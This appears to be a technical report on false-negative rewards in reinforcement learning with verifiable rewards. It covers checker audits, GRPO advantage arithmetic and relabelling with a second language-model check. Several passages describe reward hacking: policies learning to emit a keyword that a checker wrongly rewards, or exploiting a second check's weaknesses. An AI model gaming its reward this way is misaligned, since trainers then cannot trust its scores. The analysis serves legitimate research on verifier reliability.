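# Correcting False Negative Rewards with a Second Check

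## What a false negative reward is and how a second check can repair it

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, an automatic judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. A false negative reward is a low score for a correct output. Researchers have developed several ways to fix these errors without replacing the judge, and most add a second check on the outputs the judge rejected.

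*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A pirate searches seven islands, each with a one-in-five chance of holding treasure, and the problem asks for the probability that exactly four of them do. The answer key gives 448/15625. The open mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B set up the right formula and answered 0.028672, which is the same number. The checker required a fraction and rejected the decimal. A second program, which compared the values of the two expressions, accepted it. A language model acting as judge also rejected the answer.

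In a training run that zero would count against the whole solution, correct formula included.

### Rewards from an automatic judge

The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, the policy samples one or more outputs, called rollouts. The judge gives each rollout a numerical reward, and an update to the model's weights then makes the better-rewarded rollouts more likely and the others less likely. When the task has a checkable answer, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of judge errors, attributes the appeal of RLVR to its low cost, the fact that it needs no human annotation, and the widespread assumption that a model cannot easily game the reward.

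The primary check is the judge whose rewards need repair. In mathematics it is usually a rule-based checker, a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer by fixed rules. Cai and colleagues train with a checker that finds the last boxed expression in the policy's output, parses it as a number or fraction, and tests whether it equals the reference. Nothing else in the output affects the reward, so a correct answer outside the box gets no reward.

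For code and for agents that use software tools, the primary check is more often a test suite, which runs the output and inspects what happens. A test suite produces false negatives when it requires something that the task does not. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a banking task whose checking program had a list of permitted tool calls. The list omitted a harmless, read-only lookup that the task allowed, so the program rejected every correct solution in the set.

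A reward model is trained to give an output a numerical score. The score doesn't accept or reject the output unless someone sets a threshold, so a false negative here is a correct output that scores below the threshold, or below wrong outputs for the same prompt. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether an output is correct, usually with access to the reference answer. Some training runs use one as the primary check, but the repair methods mostly use it as the second check, which reviews or calibrates the first.

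A yes-or-no judgement can turn out in four ways.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | true positive | false negative |
| **Output is wrong** | false positive | true negative |

Two fractions describe how bad the false negatives are, and they are easy to mix up. The false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects. The wrong-rejection share is the share of rejected outputs that are correct. Suppose a policy produces 100 outputs, 40 of them correct, and the checker rejects 10 of the correct ones and all 60 of the wrong ones. The false-negative rate is 10 in 40, or 25%, and the wrong-rejection share is 10 in 70, or about 14%. If the policy improves until 80 of its 100 outputs are correct and the checker stays the same, the false-negative rate is still 25%. But the checker now rejects 20 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, so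 the wrong-rejection share rises to 50%. Audits of real checkers sometimes report one figure and sometimes the other.

All of this assumes that someone knows which outputs are correct. In practice, researchers use an oracle reward, a more trusted judgement than the one in the training loop, but typically too slow or too expensive to run on every rollout. Even with an oracle, the designer has to choose what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that a right number reached through flawed steps is a true positive if the designer wants right answers, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

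### What one wrong rejection does to an update

How much a false negative matters depends on how the training algorithm uses the rewards. The usual choice in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt. With n rollouts and rewards r₁ to rₙ, rollout i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / (std(r₁, …, rₙ) + ε)

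where std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. When all rewards are 0 or 1 and the checker accepts a fraction p of the group, the formula reduces, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives, to √((1 − p)/p) for every accepted rollout and −√(p/(1 − p)) for every rejected one.

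Cai and colleagues used groups of eight rollouts in their training runs. In an example group of that size, three rollouts are correct. The checker accepts two of them and rejects the third because of its format. It also rejects the five wrong rollouts. So p is 2/8, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. If a second check then changes the third correct rollout's reward from 0 to 1, p becomes 3/8 and the advantages change as follows.

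| Rollouts | Advantage before relabelling | Advantage after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, accepted from the start | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| One correct, rejected at first | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five wrong, rejected | −0.58 | −0.77 |

Before the repair, the update pushes the policy away from the third correct answer as strongly as from the five wrong ones. After the repair, it pushes the policy towards that answer. The advantages of the other seven answers also change, although their rewards stay the same, because GRPO computes each advantage relative to the rewards of the whole group.

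The exact figures depend on convention. With the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) uses in its derivation, the third rollout goes from about −0.54 to +1.21. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the rollout goes from −0.25 to +0.625. The sign changes from negative to positive in each version.

If the group instead contains only one correct answer and the checker rejects it, all eight rewards are 0. The mean and every numerator in the formula are then also 0, so the policy learns nothing from these rewards. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that the variance within a group of 0/1 rewards is zero exactly when all the rewards are identical. Relabelling the one correct rollout gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven others an advantage of −0.38. A prompt that the policy answers correctly one time in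 eight is hard for it, and Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *TinyV* that such prompts are the ones a policy can learn the most from.

False negatives cause a different problem on easy prompts. If all eight answers are correct and the checker rejects one only because of its form, that answer receives an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. Relabelling makes all eight rewards equal to 1, so the group drops out of the update, which removes the false signal without adding a new one.

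### Three kinds of repair

Relabelling changes the reward of an individual output. The primary check scores every rollout, and the second check examines those it rejects. If the second check finds the answer correct, the reward changes from 0 to 1 before the algorithm computes any advantages. TinyV, a system built by Xu and colleagues, uses a small language model to look for correct answers among those a rule-based checker rejects. Relabelling works only if the second check recognizes the correct answer that the first missed. In the pirate problem, a second check that compares values would have accepted the decimal, but the language-model judge in the same record would have left the reward at zero.

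Rate correction adjusts all the rewards, or their weights in the update, to compensate on average for the primary check's errors. It uses an estimate of how often the check errs and does not judge any single output. In the group of eight, the checker rejected one of the three correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Dividing each accepted reward by 1 − 1/3 turns the two 1s into 1.5s. The rewards now add up to 3, the true number of correct answers, even though the wrongly rejected rollout still has a reward of 0. In general, the divisor is the Youden index J, which is one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. J is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for an uninformative one.

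Plain GRPO would undo this adjustment, because multiplying every reward by 1.5 also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by 1.5, leaving the advantages almost unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections where the group's standardisation can't cancel them. They also show that the two approaches can share a second check. In one of their methods, a small language model reviews a random sample of the rejected outputs, but its verdicts are used only to estimate the false-negative rate, not to change individual rewards.

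Recalibration applies to reward models, which give scores rather than verdicts like the other checks. Suppose a reward model gives 0.35 to a correct answer with an unusual layout and 0.60 to a fluent wrong one. GRPO can use such scores directly, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, and would then favour the wrong answer. Recalibration compares the scores with a more reliable signal, such as a rule or a reference answer, and adjusts them to fit. Raising all scores by the same amount would change nothing under GRPO, because the group mean would rise equally. Any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order would also leave the wrong answer ahead, so reversing the order requires information about the outputs beyond their scores.

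In the same literature, calibration also refers to how well a policy's stated confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studies this kind of calibration in GRPO. A method could make a policy's stated confidence accurate without correcting any wrong rewards, and recalibrating a reward model need not make that confidence more accurate.

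### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, not on its other content. For example, a checker makes random errors if it rejects every correct answer with the same one-in-five probability. The rates of random errors stay the same however the policy changes.

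A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the output, such as its format or language. The rejected decimal is one example. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes another, in which a rule-based mathematics checker lost the exponent when it parsed a² and so compared the wrong expression. Systematic errors can also come from a wrong or incomplete reference answer, and a second check that relies on the same reference is likely to repeat the mistake. Because the error follows a pattern, the policy can learn to avoid it, for instance by writing fractions instead of decimals. The false-negative rate then falls during training even though the checker hasn't changed.

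False positives have the opposite effect on learning. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepts any output containing a chosen keyword, regardless of the answer. A policy that happens to produce the keyword is rewarded and learns to produce it more often. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A false negative cannot be exploitable in this sense because it gives no reward.

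### Why relabelling works in one direction

In the relabelling scheme above, the second check reviews only outputs that the first check rejected. The combined judge therefore accepts an output if either check accepts it, and a reward can change from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. Rate correction and recalibration, by contrast, can lower a reward as well as raise it.

The second check reviews only rejected answers, for two reasons. Cai and colleagues describe rule-based checkers as highly precise but brittle, meaning that the answers they accept are usually right and most of their errors are rejections of correct answers. Reviewing only the rejections also saves computation, since a language model takes far longer to check an answer than a program that compares two numbers.

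Because the second check reviews only outputs that the primary check rejected, it can't remove the primary check's false positives, and it adds a new one whenever it accepts a wrong answer. If the second check has an exploitable weakness, a policy that could never have fooled the rule-based checker can use that weakness to earn the reward. The average training reward doesn't show whether this is happening, because for a fixed set of outputs it rises whenever the second check accepts an answer, correct or not. Distinguishing recovered answers from new mistakes requires an oracle reward.

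## Audits of how often correct outputs are rejected

Researchers audit a checker by running it on a fixed set of outputs and comparing its verdicts with more trusted labels. Several groups have audited the rule-based checkers that score mathematical answers, and others have audited test suites for code. In all the mathematical audits, the checkers rejected correct answers far more often than they accepted wrong ones. The headline figures for these errors are 10.4%, 14% and 38.5%, but they can't be compared directly because they are shares of three different totals.

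### How many correct answers the checkers rejected

Xu and colleagues did their audit before they built TinyV. They took Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems with reference answers, and sampled four answers to each problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model. They scored the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training software, and kept only those it rejected even though the final result was in a box, as the checker requires. This left 226,000 answers to 95,000 problems.

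Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then judged each rejected answer against the reference. An answer counted as a false negative only if both models judged it correct. By that test, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. The share varied by problem source and exceeded 50% for CN_K12, a set of Chinese school problems.

Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with one label, for an answer that lacked part of the solution. One error in 200 is compatible with a true error rate as high as nearly 3% at the 95% confidence level, so these labels look reliable. The check was useful because the instructions to the two models could have made them lenient. The instructions described the job as finding false negatives, and all four worked examples were correct answers. But the hand check covered only answers that both models had accepted,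 not the other 139,000, which include every answer on which the models disagreed. The count of 87,000 is therefore more likely too low than too high.

To show how reliable a checker's acceptances are, an audit must include accepted answers as well as rejected ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets and sampled answers from four models of different strength. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference, producing 8,000 labelled examples. Two people independently labelled another sample of 1,000, which also included science questions. Their agreement with GPT-4o reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

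Huang and colleagues then tested three rule-based checkers on answers from the strongest of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The checker from the training framework verl mostly compares strings. The other two, from the Qwen team and from Hugging Face, also interpret LaTeX, the markup in which models write formulas. For all three checkers, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct (precision). On average, they accepted only 86% of the correct answers (recall), a false-negative rate of 14%. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets for the checkers, recall fell as low as 78%.

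Cai and colleagues ran a smaller audit with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 math problems. Their rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Cai and colleagues don't say who decided which answers were truly correct, so these counts deserve less weight than those from the other two audits.

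The judge's verdicts carried almost no information about correctness. If C of the 500 answers were correct, the judge's false-negative rate is 81/C and its false-positive rate is 168/(500 − C). The sum of these rates is smallest when C is about 205, where it is 0.96, so the Youden index J (one minus the sum) is at most 0.04 whatever the number of correct answers. Cai and colleagues say their language-model verifier receives the problem and the solution, but they don't mention a reference answer. Without one, the task would be much harder than comparing two expressions. In one case the judge accepted a long run of empty boxes as the solution to a sum whose value is −50.

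### Which correct answers the checkers rejected

Xu and colleagues sorted the causes of the wrong rejections into seven classes with 31 subtypes.

| Class | Subtypes | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and context | 4 | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting and syntax | 6 | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Mathematical notation | 5 | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 4 | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
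| Numerical form | 4 | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | 4 | (1,2,3) | (1;2;3) |
| Choice of symbols | 4 | … + πk | … + nπ |

Grok-3-mini classified each problem that had at least one false negative. Language differences were the most common cause, followed by formatting and then notation. The question in one problem is which clock shows the correct time more often, one that is a minute slow or one that has stopped. The reference is a full sentence about the stopped clock and the model's answer was "stopped", so a program that compares expressions cannot match the two.

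Some entries in the taxonomy count as false negatives only if the designer accepts rounded answers. In one, 85.71 is 600/7 rounded, and in another, 1.3% counts as equivalent to 1.27%. A designer who wants exact answers would call those rejections correct. In other problems the reference is the rounded number. For example, the reference in one is 6.46 days, and the model gave the exact 84/13.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids most such disputes by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop at the end or writing a fraction in unreduced form. The checker then compares each rewritten answer with the original. Since the two are equal by construction, every rejection is a proven false negative, and no person or language model has to judge it. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. It can also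 prove false positives, which occur when the checker accepts a rewrite that changes the meaning, such as adding one to a whole number.

The audit used 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,990 came from existing mathematics datasets. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in those datasets, too few to test. Testing 43 kinds of rewrite with four checker configurations produced 307,420 verdicts. Each configuration was scored only on the kinds of answer within its stated scope, so a checker whose scope doesn't include extracting answers from boxes was not penalized for failing to do so. The results also separate rejections from crashes and timeouts, in which the checker returns no verdict.

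| Configuration | Tests | Accepted | Largest cause of failure (share of its failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade: string, then number, then symbolic algebra | 31,266 | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| math-verify, default LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

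The last two rows are settings of one library, Hugging Face's math-verify, yet they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs, so a reader can't tell from the library's name alone how often correct answers are rejected. Unlike the other three, the cascade was right about every equivalent answer on which it returned a verdict, and all its failures were crashes while reading the expression. If a training run turns a crash into a reward of 0, the policy would still lose the reward for those answers.

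Xin describes the 41-point spread as a difference on identical inputs, but the number of tests per configuration ranges from 22,953 to 31,266 because the configurations are meant to handle different kinds of answer. Without the generated reference answers, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, which is still a large gap of about 31 points, and the cascade moves narrowly ahead of the string normalizer.

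Xin's finding about causes needs caution because it partly reflects how many times each kind of rewrite was tested. Xin concludes that most of the trouble lies in untidy strings rather than difficult mathematical notation, since a final full stop or line break causes so many of the failures. But whitespace and punctuation also make up 15,704 of the 31,266 tests for math-verify's default setting. That setting rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but sets added little to the total because there were only 634 tests of them. Xin acknowledges that the audit doesn't estimate how often models write each form, so it can't show which causes matter most in training. It does identify a simple fix, which is to strip a trailing full stop before comparing answers.

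The two accounts of causes also differ because they count different things. Xin treats mismatches in units and surrounding text as a matter of specification, which the audit reports separately and never scores as an error. Xu and colleagues count the same kinds of mismatch as false negatives, and language differences are their largest class. The answer about the stopped clock would still be rejected even with better handling of whitespace.

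The rewrites that change the meaning also exposed false positives. When the reference was a whole number of 10,000 or more, the cascade accepted all 206 answers that were off by one. Below 10,000 it accepted none. The cascade allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, which is exactly one when the reference is 10,000. The other three configurations rejected every such answer. High precision is typical of rule-based checkers but not guaranteed, and this error is systematic because it depends entirely on the size of the reference number.

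### Putting the rates on one scale

Xu and colleagues' 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct. Huang and colleagues' 14% is a false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that were rejected. Cai and colleagues' 10.4% (52 of 500) is a share of all answers.

The published counts allow a rough conversion of the 38.5%. The converted figures below are arithmetic on the published numbers and do not come from the audits.

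1. Four answers to each of about 250,000 problems make about 1,000,000 answers.
2. The checker rejected 226,000 boxed answers, so it accepted at most 774,000.
3. If all 774,000 were correct, the total number of correct answers was 774,000 + 87,000 = 861,000.
4. The false-negative rate is then 87,000 / 861,000, or about 10%.

This is close to a lower bound. Some answers had no box, which reduces the number the checker can have accepted. With 100,000 such answers, the false-negative rate would rise to about 11.4%. The rate would also rise if the checker accepted any wrong answers or if the two language models failed to recognize any correct ones. It could be lower mainly because the size of the collection is given only as "over 250,000" problems. If the collection held 260,000, the minimum would fall to 9.7%.

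Calculating error rates from the MATH500 count requires an estimate of how many answers were correct. Cai and colleagues report elsewhere that the same untrained model scores 52.0% on MATH500, or 260 of 500. If the rule-based checker produced that score, it accepted 260 answers and wrongly rejected another 52, so the false-negative rate is 52/312 (about 17%) and the wrong-rejection share is 52/240 (about 22%). If 52.0% is instead the true accuracy, the false-negative rate is 52/260 (20%) and the wrong-rejection share is 52/292 (about 18%). Both calculations are approximate because the score is an average over repeated samples, while the error count appears to come from a single set of answers.

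Huang and colleagues don't report what share of the rejected answers were correct, but one of their baselines provides an estimate. They took the 32B model's answers that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted, and the baseline labeled each one true or false at random. Because the labels are random, the baseline's precision (the share of correct answers among those it labels true) approximates the share of correct answers in the whole set. This precision averaged 17% across the four datasets and ranged from 7% to 24%. The estimate is noisy. Random labeling should find half the correct answers, but on one dataset it found only 30%, which suggests that the set contained few correct answers.

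| Audit | Headline figure | Share of | False-negative rate | Wrong-rejection share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 38.5% | rejected answers | at least about 10% (converted) | 38.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 14% | correct answers | 14% | about 17% (converted, one checker) |
| Cai and colleagues | 10.4% | all answers | about 17–20% (converted) | about 18–22% (converted) |

The audits look much closer together when their headline figures are converted to false-negative rates, and their order may reverse. The lowest headline figure becomes a rate of 17% to 20%, while the highest could be as low as 10%.

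The model's accuracy accounts for much of the original gap. If a verifier rejects 14% of correct outputs and accepts no incorrect ones, and the model is right 80% of the time, about 36% of the rejections are wrong. Xu and colleagues could therefore have found a high share of wrong rejections simply because their model solved most of the problems.

Papers often misstate or omit the denominator of the 38% figure. The abstract by Xu and colleagues presents it as a share of all the model's responses, but the body of the paper says it is a share of the rejected ones. Cai and colleagues describe it correctly in their text but present it as a rate of false negatives in a figure caption. Xin cites "false-negative rates near 38%" and calls the new measurements a lower bound on that quantity.

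A designer who mistook 38.5% for the false-negative rate would use the wrong multiplier in rate correction. With no false positives, they would multiply accepted rewards by about 1.63, but if the true rate were 10%, the correct multiplier would be about 1.11.

The acceptance rates in Xin's audit can't be directly converted into false-negative rates on real answers. Math-verify's default setting accepted 79.9% of the audit's correct answers, a false-negative rate of 20.1%, but these were artificial rewrites of reference answers, and half the tests concerned whitespace and punctuation. On real answers from two reasoning models, Huang and colleagues measured an average recall of 92% for the Hugging Face checker, a false-negative rate of 8%. Real answers could also be rejected for reasons that rewriting a reference can't reproduce, such as an error in the reference itself.

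### Machine labels and changing policies

Apart from the tests on rewritten references, these audits mostly depend on labels from language models. The human checks suggest that the labels are good on average, but the labelling models, like the checker, use the reference answers. If a reference is wrong, GPT-4o can mark a correct answer as wrong because it doesn't match, and the checker's rejection then looks justified. Xu and colleagues report that their two models found three problems with wrong references, but they don't say how many others the models may have missed.

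Labels can also share errors with the second check. TinyV was trained on labels from the same two language models that supplied the audit's verdicts. If those models consistently accept a certain kind of wrong answer, TinyV may have learned to do the same, and a test against their labels would count the mistake as correct. An independent audit of a second check therefore needs labels from another source.

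Using a fixed set of outputs is a further limitation, because training changes what the policy writes. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker's recall fell as the models that wrote the answers became stronger. Its recall averaged 92% for the two reasoning models, well below its recall on the weaker models' answers. They attribute the fall to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. A weak model rarely solves those problems, so the checker has few chances to reject a correct answer to them.

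The subject of the questions affects the false-negative rate even more. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions, the same checker's recall was 47%, so it rejected more than half of the correct answers. A rate measured on school mathematics would badly understate how often correct answers are rejected in a training run that includes science.

During training, the false-negative rate can fall as the policy learns to use a format the checker accepts, but can also rise as the policy begins to solve problems with more complicated answers. An audit of one model's answers can't show which effect will be larger.

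Xu and colleagues came closer to an answer by auditing rollouts from two training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems, using only Prime Verifier for the rewards. Their two language models then judged the rollouts separately, without changing any reward. On average, Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts. This is again a share of all rollouts, not just the correct ones, so the false-negative rate must have been higher.

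The effect on whole groups was largest early in training. At one point, the checker rejected all eight rollouts for 50% of the problems in a batch, while the language models found no correct rollout for 35%. For the 15% of problems that make up the difference, the policy had produced at least one correct answer, but every reward was 0, so the group provided no training signal for GRPO. The gap narrowed later in the runs.

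Xu and colleagues also measured the cumulative share of problems with at least one false negative, which rose during training to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They suggest that the models were exploring answer formats that the checker didn't recognize. But a problem stays in the count after its first wrong rejection, so the share can't fall, and it would rise even if false negatives became rarer with every step.

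The choice of problems may also have raised these figures. Xu and colleagues selected problems on which other models had low pass rates. A pass rate can be low because the problem is hard or because the checker often rejects correct answers, so this selection probably favours problems prone to false negatives. The rollouts came from policies trained on Prime Verifier's rewards. Training on relabelled rewards would not discourage the answer forms that Prime Verifier rejects in the same way, so the resulting policy's false-negative rate under that checker could be quite different.

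## What relabelling does to the error rates

In the audits, rule-based mathematics checkers had a false-negative rate of very roughly 10% to 20%. A second check of the rejected answers lowers that rate but also accepts some wrong answers. Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on the error rates of both checks and on how often the policy answers correctly. The formulas and worked examples below are this report's own arithmetic, not results from the cited papers.

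### The combined rates

The primary check has a false-positive rate a and a false-negative rate b. The second check runs only on the outputs that the primary check rejected. Among those, it accepts a share a₂ of the wrong ones and rejects a share b₂ of the correct ones.

A wrong output can earn a reward in two ways. The primary check may accept it (probability a), or the primary check may reject it (probability 1 − a) and the second check then accept it (probability a₂). A correct output misses its reward only if both checks reject it. Therefore:

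- combined false-positive rate = a + (1 − a)a₂
- combined false-negative rate = b × b₂

The Youden index J starts at 1 − a − b, and relabelling raises it only if

b(1 − b₂) > (1 − a)a₂

The left side is the share of correct outputs that the second check recovers, and the right side is the share of wrong outputs that it newly accepts.

Suppose the primary check accepts no wrong outputs (a = 0) and rejects 14% of correct ones (b = 0.14), the average that Huang and colleagues measured. Suppose also that the second check rejects 40% of the correct outputs it reviews (b₂ = 0.4) and accepts 3% of the wrong ones (a₂ = 0.03). The false-negative rate then falls from 14% to 5.6%, the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 3%, and J rises from 0.86 to 0.914. With the same b₂, J would fall below its starting value only if a₂ exceeded 8.4%.

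### Easy and hard prompts

The number of correct outputs affects how many good and bad relabellings there are, but not J, which depends only on rates. The table applies the same two checks to 1,000 outputs for an easier and a harder prompt.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Half are correct | One in ten is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that the primary check rejects | 70 | 14 |
| Correct outputs that the second check recovers | 42 | 8.4 |
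| Wrong outputs that the second check accepts | 15 | 27 |
| Share of relabelled outputs that are correct | 74% | 24% |
| Wrong rewards before relabelling | 70 | 14 |
| Wrong rewards after relabelling | 43 | 32.6 |

Relabelling removes well over a third of the wrong rewards on the easier prompt but more than doubles them on the harder one, although J rises by the same amount on both. A hard prompt has fewer correct outputs for the second check to recover and more wrong ones for it to accept by mistake. With these rates, relabelling adds more errors than it removes whenever fewer than about 26% of the outputs are correct. That is awkward because Xu and colleagues expect recovered answers to be most valuable on hard prompts.

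A higher J doesn't guarantee a stronger signal in GRPO either. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model of training to show that the average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. In the example, relabelling raises this gap from 1.74 to 1.83 when half the outputs are correct. When one in ten is correct, it lowers the gap from 3.07 to 2.80, because the extra acceptances increase σ proportionally more than J.

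That formula assumes a large group. In groups of eight, relabelling also reduces the number of groups in which every reward is 0, which roughly offsets the loss. Averaged over all possible groups of eight, the push towards correct answers grows by about 6% on the easier prompt and about 2% on the harder one. The small gain on the harder prompt is the net result of many updates towards wrong answers and somewhat fewer towards recovered ones.

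The example also assumes the same error rates for every prompt, which is unlikely in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model-based verifier working without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a primary check behaves this way, hard prompts will have more wrongly rejected answers to recover than the example assumes, but a second check that behaves this way will recover a smaller share of them. The share of wrong answers that the verifier in that study correctly rejected also fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. A verifier with a reference answer should do much better, but a₂ could still rise during training.

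### One wrong acceptance in an all-wrong group

A group of eight wrong answers causes no GRPO update if both checks reject them all. But if the second check accepts one by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of √7 (about +2.65), the largest that 0/1 rewards can give in a group of eight, and the update pushes the policy towards a wrong answer. A group's only correct answer gets the same advantage when the second check recovers it.

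This can happen often even when a₂ is low. If a₂ = 0.03 and errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of eight wrong answers is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. On the prompt where one answer in ten is correct, 43% of groups contain no correct answer, so about 9% of all groups get an update based entirely on mistakes. In only about 3.5% of groups does the second check recover a correct answer when the group would otherwise have had no reward. When half the answers are correct, these figures fall to under 0.1% and about 0.5%, so useful updates are more common than mistaken ones.

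Errors within a group may not be independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for the failures of rule-based checkers across eight rollouts, on a scale where 0 means no clustering by prompt and 1 means complete clustering. They add that shared prompt difficulty may explain part of this clustering. If a second check's mistakes cluster in the same way, they will affect fewer all-wrong groups than independent mistakes would, but reward several wrong answers in each affected group.

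Some training systems discard groups whose rewards are all the same. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Gupta and Joshi describe, does this to avoid using computation on groups that provide no training signal. One wrongly accepted answer is enough to get a group of wrong answers past this filter.

### Measuring the second check on rejected outputs

The rates a₂ and b₂ apply only to outputs that the primary check rejected. A test set of ordinary outputs can give a very misleading value for b₂, because most correct answers in it are easy to recognize and would never reach the second check.

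Huang and colleagues tested the same verifiers on all answers and on only those that the Hugging Face checker had not accepted. Across their four mathematical datasets, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rejected on average about 7% of all correct answers, but 49% of the correct answers that the checker had not accepted. With b = 0.14, a designer who used 7% for b₂ would expect a combined false-negative rate of about 1%, while using 49% gives a better estimate of about 7%. The model's precision was also higher on the full set, where about 99% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 84% on the answers that the checker had not accepted.

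The false-positive rate changes less. If the primary check accepts no wrong outputs, every wrong output reaches the second check, and a₂ is the second check's false-positive rate on all wrong outputs. The outputs should still come from the policy in training, because another model may make mistakes that are easier or harder to spot.

The break-even condition can fail on real data. Huang and colleagues paired the Hugging Face checker with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They don't report a₂, but it can be estimated from the model's precision and recall and the share of rejected answers that were correct. The precision of their random-labelling baseline suggests that this share was about 7% on DeepscaleR and 18% on Skywork-OR1, two of the four datasets.

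| | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|
| b, correct answers that the primary check rejected | 6.5% | 12.3% |
| b₂, correct answers among these that the second check also rejected | 50% | 67% |
| Share of relabelled answers that were correct | 70% | 52% |
| a₂, estimated | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| Change in J, estimated | +0.016 | −0.025 |

The same second check improved the rewards on DeepscaleR and made them worse on Skywork-OR1, even though the primary check left more correct answers to recover on Skywork-OR1. The estimates of a₂ are rough, but J would still rise on DeepscaleR if the share of rejected answers that were correct were below about 13%, and would still fall on Skywork-OR1 if that share were above about 12%. Huang and colleagues' direct test of the combined judge is consistent with this. On Skywork-OR1, recall rose from 87.7% to 90.3% while precision dropped from 98.8% to 95.4%.

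To measure both rates, researchers need to have an oracle label a random sample of the primary check's rejections, including those the second check also rejects. If the oracle labels only outputs the second check accepts, the count omits correct answers that both checks rejected, and b₂ looks too low. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, a study of medical screening trials that give two tests in series, discusses a similar problem called differential verification bias, which inflates a test's apparent sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects). This bias arises when researchers use different methods to confirm patients' true condition, depending on their test results.

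The most important figure for the break-even condition is the second verifier's false-positive rate, which published work often leaves out. Gupta and Joshi point out that this rate is unreported for TinyV and for most of the stronger verifiers proposed as a remedy.

### Shared blind spots

b₂ depends on how much the two checks' mistakes overlap, so it can't be worked out from their overall false-negative rates alone. Suppose the primary check rejects 14% of all correct outputs and the second check rejects 10%. If the mistakes are independent, b₂ is 10% and the combined false-negative rate is 1.4%. If the primary check also rejects every correct output that the second check rejects, b₂ is 10/14, or about 71%, and the combined rate is 10%. With a₂ at 3%, J would then rise only from 0.86 to 0.87.

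If both checks rely on the same wrong reference answer, their false negatives will overlap, however capable the second check is. Overlap in false positives is less of a problem. If both checks would accept a wrong answer, the primary check has already rewarded it and the second check is never run on it, so relabelling adds no new error.

Xin cites evidence that rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers because their parsing is brittle, while model-based judges tend to accept wrong answers because of reward hacking. If so, a language model would be a good choice for recovering the rules' false negatives, but its typical mistake would be to accept a wrong answer, which relabelling would then reward.

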